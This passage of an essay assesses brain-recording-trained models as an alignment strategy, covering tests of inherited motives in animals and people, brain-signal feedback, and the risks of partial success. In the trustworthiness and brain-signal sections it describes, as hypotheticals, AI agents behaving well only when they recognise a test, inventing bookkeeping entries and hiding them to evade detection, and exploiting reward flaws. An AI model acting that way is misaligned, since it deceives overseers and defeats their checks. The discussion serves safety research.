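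To run this test, researchers would train the model only on data from rats with normal sodium levels, put it in a simulated body, and lower the body's sodium. If the model had copied the motive, the bitter taste should become attractive to it at once. If it had only learned how well-nourished rats behave, its response should stay the same. Researchers could also check whether its internal activity changes as it does in rats. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt, activity in certain dopamine neurons normally fell below baseline, but rose sharply if the rats were short of sodium.

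A system can respond to needs in this way without having learned from a brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a conventional reinforcement-learning agent a drive function, which tracks how far the body is from its ideal state. This lets the agent model how a need for sodium changes responses to salt. If engineers gave a brain-trained agent a similar function, they would need a control trained on scrambled recordings to find out whether the brain data contributed anything.

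Researchers could compare how a missed meal, a sleepless night or a dose of ghrelin affects human donors with how similar changes affect the model. They should test several needs, because a model might have learned only a general state of discomfort. Hunger and tiredness can both make a person irritable, for example, but food relieves only hunger.

### Matching the effects of lesions and stimulation

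In perturbation matching, researchers silence or stimulate corresponding parts of the donor's brain and the model, then compare the effects. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this comparison can reveal more than prediction does.

The researchers first built two artificial circuits, each with 500 neurons divided between areas A and B. In one circuit, signals went only from A to B, and in the other they went both ways. The two circuits' ordinary activity was almost identical. The researchers then fitted two types of network to that activity, a generic one and one with some biological rules built in.

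The generic networks were slightly better at matching ordinary activity they had not been trained on. But when the researchers stimulated or silenced area B, the generic networks mispredicted the change in area A's response rate by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 points for the biological ones. Two rules accounted for most of this difference. Each neuron could only excite or only inhibit the others, and inhibitory neurons could connect only within their own area.

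The team repeated the comparison with recordings from mice that had learned to lick a spout after feeling a touch on a whisker. The networks had to predict how switching off parts of the cortex would change how often the mice licked. Again, the generic network matched ordinary activity better but made modestly larger errors about the effects of switching areas off (21 points, against 16). Sourmpis and colleagues suspect that their rules helped because the experiments targeted particular types of cell. A test with hormones might require different rules. Still, the results are good evidence that the model that best predicts ordinary activity can have the wrong mechanism.

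*Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a model based on neural wiring. It tests a simulated worm against experiments in which researchers destroyed neurons that real worms use to respond to touch.

A model that predicts human brain activity without sharing human motivations could still pass if its training data included enough lesions and stimulation, so the test has to include some it hasn't seen. Such a model may also have no part that corresponds to the hypothalamus, which would make some comparisons impossible. In people, drugs can partly substitute for surgery in these tests. Researchers could record brain activity in Parkinson's patients before they start taking dopamine agonists, then test whether a model predicts which of them will begin to gamble. The model would need some way to represent the drug's effects.

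### Choices withheld from training

Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably invent one. A faithful emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. This is a thought experiment, but it suggests a useful way to test brain-trained models, by comparing their choices with the donor's in kinds of situations that the training data left out.

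For example, researchers might record the bookkeeper as she makes decisions about real money, and withhold from training all the decisions she makes in private. Suppose she makes 100 private decisions, each between two options, and chooses as most people would in 80 of them. A model could get those 80 right by learning what people usually do. If it also got 10 of the other 20 right, it would score 90 per cent overall, but do no better than chance on the choices that distinguish her from other people. Researchers should also ask her to repeat some decisions a month later, because her consistency limits how well any model can predict her choices, much as a noise ceiling does.

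A model trained on a person's brain activity might predict even her unusual choices but still represent her honesty as fear of discovery. Testing the model on pairs of situations that differ in one detail, such as whether anyone could find out about a bribe, would help reveal this error.

### A complete test on a worm

*C. elegans* would be a good animal for trying several of these tests together, because researchers can identify every one of its neurons. In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed worms behind a barrier of concentrated glycerol, which can kill them, with the smell of food on the other side. Worms that had gone six hours without food crossed more often than well-fed ones.

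This increase depends on a pair of neurons called ADF, which release serotonin. In a well-fed worm, ADF responds to the smell only through signals from other neurons. When the worm is hungry, signals from its gut cause ADF to produce a receptor that detects the smell directly. Lei and colleagues could not detect this receptor in well-fed worms, so even perfect recordings of well-fed worms might contain no trace of it.

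Researchers could train one autoregressive model on well-fed worms and another on both well-fed and hungry worms, using recordings of neural activity and movement. They would put each model in a simulated body with an energy level that fell over time and rose after meals. They would train neither model on results from worms with altered neurons, and would fix both models' parameters before testing. The table compares what Lei and colleagues found with what two flawed models would probably do.

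| Change | Real worms | Model trained only on well-fed worms | Model that learned "more ADF activity means more risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours without food | Cross more | No change | Crosses more |
| ADF silenced in hungry worms | Cross less | No change | Crosses less |
| Other serotonin neurons (NSM or HSN) silenced in hungry worms | No change | No change | No change |
| ADF made unusually sensitive to the smell in hungry worms | Cross less | No change | Crosses more |

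The last row is the most informative. A moderate release of serotonin encourages a hungry worm to cross, but a larger release acts mainly on different neurons and discourages it. A certain gut infection also discourages crossing. The second model would correctly predict the effects of hunger and of silencing ADF, but it would wrongly predict what happens when ADF becomes more active than it ever was in the recordings.

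Hunger should also go away after a meal. Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that only about 20 per cent of well-fed worms crossed a toxic copper barrier. More crossed after two or three hours without food, but the crossing rate returned to normal after at least three hours of feeding. Smelling food for three hours without eating did not return it to normal. If merely smelling food reduced a simulated worm's hunger, the simulated worm would have a way to relieve hunger without eating that real worms lack.

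*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) proposes studying shortcuts of this kind, among other faults, in detailed simulations of worms, fruit flies and zebrafish, including their bodies and surroundings. Existing safety tests for AI agents would be adapted to the simulated animals. These tests check, for example, whether an agent allows people to interrupt it, avoids harmful side effects, or exploits flaws in its reward. The paper compares exploiting reward flaws to addiction. It suggests studying how susceptible different species are to this fault, then adding components to the simulations that might reduce the risk.

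They admit that adapting the tests to realistic nervous systems would be very difficult. They planned to build their simulations from biological detail rather than by fitting networks to recordings. The worm experiment could compare both approaches against the same living animal. Success would show only that a model had copied one need in a very simple creature, but failure would be a bad sign for human models, since researchers can record and manipulate a worm's nervous system far more completely than a person's.

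### Why trustworthiness is harder to test

Researchers can make 200 worms hungry in a few hours, but they cannot give the bookkeeper control of a country's treasury to see whether she steals from it. They could put her in charge of other volunteers' payments, but she would know she was in a study, the sums were small, and the researchers would intervene if she did anything terrible. Researchers are therefore least likely to have a human answer to compare with the model's in the situations that matter most for trustworthiness.

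Serious failures may also be rare. If an agent steals at 1 in 10,000 opportunities, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 independent opportunities without stealing (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would need about 30,000 tests without a theft to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. They could run that many tests in simulation, but 30,000 variations on a false expense claim would reveal little about how the agent would behave if it controlled a bank.

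A dishonest agent may have good reason to behave well during a test, unlike a hungry mouse, which has no reason to hide its hunger. Researchers can make it seem that no one is watching, but an agent that recognises the test will know it is being observed.

Tests of trustworthiness also need a standard other than the donor's behavior, because a perfect copy of a person whom power would corrupt would pass every test of inheritance and still be unsafe. Whoever designs the tests would have to decide how a decent person should act in each situation, including situations no decent person has ever faced.

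Perturbing an agent's internal states could help researchers investigate its reasons for acting without waiting for a rare disaster. They might take an agent that refuses small bribes, weaken its internal states one at a time, and see which changes make it accept. If it began to accept bribes once they had weakened its fear of discovery, that would suggest it might also accept them when it didn't expect to be caught. But they would first have to find that fear in the network, and a model that predicts brain activity without working like a human brain might not represent it as a separate state.

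## Recording-trained models as an alignment strategy

A brain-trained model would have to pass tests like these before anyone could safely put it in charge of a bank. But developers could also use brain recordings for less ambitious purposes, some of which would work even if the model inherited very little of a donor's character.

### A cheaper stand-in for emulation

The most ambitious plan is to train a model on a trusted person's brain activity and use it in place of an emulation. The model might cost far less to run than an emulation would. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 online assessment written with help from an AI model, estimates that one detailed emulation running at human speed would need 10,000–40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, an emulation using 20,000 chips would cost $40,000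 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A recording-trained model doesn't store the state of every synapse, so it could be much smaller.

For this plan to work, almost everything about the donor has to transfer, including her motives, the way experience changes them, and her reactions to powers she has never held. If her competence transfers without her scruples, the developers will have given a trusted person's authority to an agent with unreliable values. Thiergart's objection that the network no longer shares the brain's structure applies fully here. The assessment has doubts even about real emulations, arguing that small errors in the rules for changing synapses could act like long-term drug use, and that uploading might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". A model trained on a few hours of recordings is even less likely to have the right rules.

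### Copies that do alignment research

Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, an AI safety researcher, is interested in low-resolution uploads that would do alignment research. They might fit into a plan like OpenAI's "superalignment", in which AI systems do much of the work of aligning more capable ones. Such an upload would need its donor's research judgement and her honesty about results, at least for the length of each task, but not her whole character.

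Models trained on brain data could be given very short tasks. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expects such data to yield models that behave like a person for some number of seconds. Many of them could then work together in an arrangement known as HCH, in which a person answers a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of herself, who can delegate in turn to further copies. Each copy would have little time to drift. But the essay's author asks whether models that behave like a person for 30 seconds could achieve enough in any feasible arrangement, and how they would improve on modern AI models, which can work for longer.

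Copies are also poor at catching one another's mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw in a safety argument 10 per cent of the time, all three will miss it in one case in 1,000, whereas three copies with the same error rate that overlook the same flaws will all miss it in one case in ten.

A failure in this research would do less immediate harm than a dishonest agent with access to a bank, because people could check the research before acting on it. But they might miss a subtle error and deploy a dangerous system as a result. Research also takes months, and the 2026 assessment is fairly optimistic only about compressing the next few seconds of an emulation's behaviour into a smaller network. It is much less confident about how someone's beliefs develop over months or years.

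### Brain signals in place of ratings

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of Zander Labs, coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for a device that reads a person's mental state without requiring surgery or effort. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, he calls his field's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". He argues that continuous feedback from the brain could train AI much better than ratings do. Someone who reads a long answer may give it a single score, but a headset might register unease at one particular sentence, including unease that the reader is too hurried or too polite to report.

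This use requires the signal to reflect what the person would approve of if she understood what the system had done, but doesn't require the model to inherit anyone's motives. However, she can only react to what she notices. Suppose a bookkeeping system gains 1 point by finishing early with an invented entry, and loses 10 points whenever its user's brain activity shows alarm at one. If she spots 5 per cent of invented entries, the average penalty is 0.5 points, so training favours inventing them, and hiding them better would lower the penalty further.

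Institute for Progress' *Mapping the brain for alignment* makes the related criticism that training on human ratings shapes outward behaviour and seems to leave a system's internal drives untouched. Replacing the ratings with brain signals doesn't answer this. The signals would also help a system that wanted to manipulate its user, and the podcast with Zander itself discusses the risk of social networks exploiting people's unconscious reactions. Better feedback would still be worth having, but Zander's claim that it could solve alignment goes well beyond the evidence, which so far comes mostly from robots that learn from people's error signals.

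### A mild constraint on ordinary AI

Developers could instead build an ordinary AI system and use brain data to improve one of its properties. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the roadmap, argues that we needn't copy the whole brain. Its example is an adversarial attack that makes an image classifier label a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Larger datasets and more computing power have not solved this problem, and people rarely make such mistakes.

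Here only the useful property has to transfer, and developers can measure directly whether it has. If it hasn't, they have wasted some money and can go back to the original system. The benefit is also limited, since recognising chihuahuas reliably would not necessarily make a robot more honest. According to the essay, many of the abilities most relevant to safety are poorly understood, such as how people balance competing rewards and simulate other minds to cooperate.

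### What brain data would add to language models

Language models already learn from human output, and on a far larger scale. Someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute for 100,000 hours, the total length of freely available brain recordings, would produce 900 million words, while large language models train on trillions. Brain recordings do contain many more numbers per hour than speech. The main training data for TRIBE v2 contain about 33 billion measurements of the cortex, although measurements at neighbouring points are largely redundant. Recordings of single neurons are more detailed, but Mineault and colleagues report that ten datasets account for over 94 per cent of the neuron-hours in one major archive, and most of those come from zebrafish and mice.

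The 2026 assessment argues that language models already have a rich model of human values, and that researchers can learn more through interviews and experiments with people. This is a strong argument against collecting brain data just to teach a machine what people value. A language model can already explain why keeping a lost wallet is wrong, and its developers worry mainly about whether it will act accordingly.

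Brain data might still help with this, because recordings can capture temptation and restraint that never appear in text. The dataset could be small, since a little well-chosen data can have a large effect on a trained model. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour across many subjects with 6,000 examples. But nobody has shown that recordings would make a better small dataset than the alternatives. In the one direct test on moral judgement, by Karpov and colleagues, adding fMRI made no measurable difference.

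In a fair comparison, two teams would have the same budget and volunteers. One would record the volunteers' brain activity as they made difficult choices, and the other would ask them to explain their choices aloud. Each team would fine-tune the same language model on its data, and independent testers would check which version behaved better in new situations. If the model trained on explanations behaved as well as the other, there would be little reason to pay for scanners.

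The assessment also argues that a person's emulation would not obviously be more trustworthy than a language model, since engineers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more effort into testing it. A recording-trained network is also an artificial network, so it is just as open to inspection. But engineers would have less experience inspecting one, because most interpretability research concerns language models.

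### Ambition, feasibility and time

The approaches with the most potential tend to be the hardest. Mineault and colleagues describe biologically detailed emulation as a "challenging but perhaps most direct path" to human-like AI, but say its difficulties make it less appealing for roughly the next seven years. In May 2024, 60 specialists discussed the options at a Foresight Institute workshop in Berkeley. The workshop summary reports that supporters of low-fidelity approaches consider them faster and cheaper than high-fidelity emulation. It describes implants and similar enhancements as an expensive, slow and risky route to alignment, though this assessment doesn't cover Zander's non-invasive headsets. The summary also describes a cheaper and faster option of building what researchers learn about empathy and other social abilities into AI, without copying anyone.

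Brain-data collection is growing slowly by the standards of AI. Stanford plans to collect 14,000 hours over five years, which is 2,800 hours a year, or about 3 per cent of the public total in 2024. The assessment cites a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. The number of chips doesn't directly measure capability, and Stanford is only one project, but the gap is very wide. It is wider still for emulation, which the assessment estimates has fewer than 500 people working specifically on it worldwide and funding of probably the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

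AI could narrow the gap by speeding up neuroscience. Jain and Lichtman argue in *From Pixels to Minds* that AI will drive much of the progress in mapping the brain's wiring. AI should also help analyse brain activity, but an hour of recording will still take an hour of a volunteer's time. More scanners and volunteers would help, and adding them is mostly a matter of money.

Timing is nevertheless one of the better arguments for recording-trained models over emulation. According to the assessment, human emulation would take at least about a year even after AI could do most of the intellectual work, because laboratories would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice, and slice and image a human brain. Recording-trained models already exist in simple forms. But a model meant to replace ordinary AI would have to keep up with it, or every developer would have to hold back until the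 model caught up. Using brain signals as a reward or brain data as a constraint avoids this problem, because developers could add either to the AI they were already building.

### Whether partial success would do harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, but objects to what researchers would produce on the way. They would first have accurate models of single neurons, then of patches of cortex, then perhaps of a whole mouse brain. AI companies could enlarge these partial models and train them for performance, without whatever else makes a person decent. The essay concludes that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad", and that a project is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. It also argues that the work is too large and complex for one secret project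 to plausibly finish without leaking anything.

The argument is easier to assess as a sum. Let p be the chance of full success and B its benefit, and let q be the chance of stopping partway and H the harm that follows. The research is worth doing if:

pB > qH

If p is 2 per cent and q is 40 per cent, the benefit of success has to be more than 20 times the harm of partial success.

For recording-trained models, p is probably even lower, because more recordings of the same kind would not eventually turn one into a faithful copy. But H looks smaller as well, because brain-tuning has improved speech models only modestly and a frozen network doesn't contain the brain's learning algorithm. H would be much larger if someone used recordings to recover that algorithm. The 2026 assessment estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring that arrival forward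 by only about a day. This estimate is a very rough average from an appendix written mostly by an AI model, and it is of little use for judging the effect of a rare breakthrough, which is the essay's concern. The essay's author admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and to having formed these opinions recently.

Another commenter replies that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, and that a superintelligence grown from an emulated chimpanzee would probably be better aligned than one made by scaling up language models. This is a version of the argument that simulations need only be better than the alternative. The essay's author answers that someone else could turn the unfinished parts into a dangerous system before the safer one was ready. A simpler objection to recording-trained models is that there is no evidence yet that they would be safer than the realistic alternative,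 a language model developed with the same money and care.

### Mapping the drives before copying the mind

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that the money should instead help neuroscientists understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and the cortex much later. If they understood the cortex first, engineers would have powerful learning algorithms but no idea how to make the resulting AI compassionate. He thinks neuroscience is currently heading toward that outcome, because researchers with a talent for algorithms mostly study the cortex and other learning regions.

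Mapping connections fits his preferred order. He argues that a wiring map of the cortex mainly shows what one brain has learned, and little about how it learned. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show hundreds of peculiar circuits that do specific jobs, including some that presumably make people care about one another. A commenter on the essay about partial success defends connectomics on the same grounds, and estimates that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of the few thousand relevant groups of neurons each year. At that rate, the work would take centuries. The Institute for Progress also criticises existing maps of brain fragments for omitting the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

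Byrnes would welcome emulation before other human-level AI but considers it unrealistic. A connectome leaves out molecular detail that nobody can simulate in full, so researchers have to understand a circuit to know which details matter. By the time they understood enough circuits to emulate a person, somebody could build a brain-like AI without copying anyone. He thinks that if a complete human connectome had already been recorded by then, good secrecy and luck might allow a few years in which emulations existed but other human-level AI did not.

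The essay makes two objections to mapping. Publishing a connectome might help others build dangerous partial emulations, and studying rewards separately from intelligence may miss what values are, since a very intelligent mind can revise its own values. Byrnes's plan also depends on someone turning circuit diagrams into a usable theory of compassion, which nobody has done.

Recording-trained models fit poorly with his priorities. He writes that he would happily trade 20 fMRI papers for one that traces neural connections. A network that predicts activity in the cortex doesn't explain how a drive works. Recordings from the animal hypothalamus would be more useful to him because they could help test what a mapped circuit does.

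### The danger of seeming human

A brain-trained model that had inherited little could still be very convincing. Suppose 10 per cent of such models have their donor's motives, and 95 per cent of those seem human in conversation. Suppose 80 per cent of the others seem human too, because training rewarded them for responding as people do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a human-seeming model has the donor's motives is:

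(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.12

The conversation should therefore raise an observer's confidence only from 10 to 12 per cent. Someone who assumed that only 5 per cent of the other models could pass for human would arrive at 68 per cent. That kind of assumption is usually safe with people, because nearly everyone who talks like a person has roughly human needs and feelings. It fails for a machine that developers have trained to talk like a person.

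Language models raise the same problem, but the case for trusting a brain-trained model sounds more persuasive. Its developers can truthfully say that it learned from a real woman's brain, and customers may take this to mean that it has her conscience. Terms such as "digital twin" encourage this mistake. Developers might also make it and skip monitoring that they would insist on for an ordinary AI system, which would make the model more dangerous than a language model with the same faults.

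Developers could reduce this risk by stating what they recorded, which tests the model has passed, and what hasn't been tested. For example, they might report that the model predicts fMRI signals in people watching films, but that nobody has tested its honesty. They could also use only those results to decide what the model is allowed to do. A bank that would not let a language model approve payments unsupervised should not make an exception for one because it hesitates in the same way as the bank's bookkeeper.
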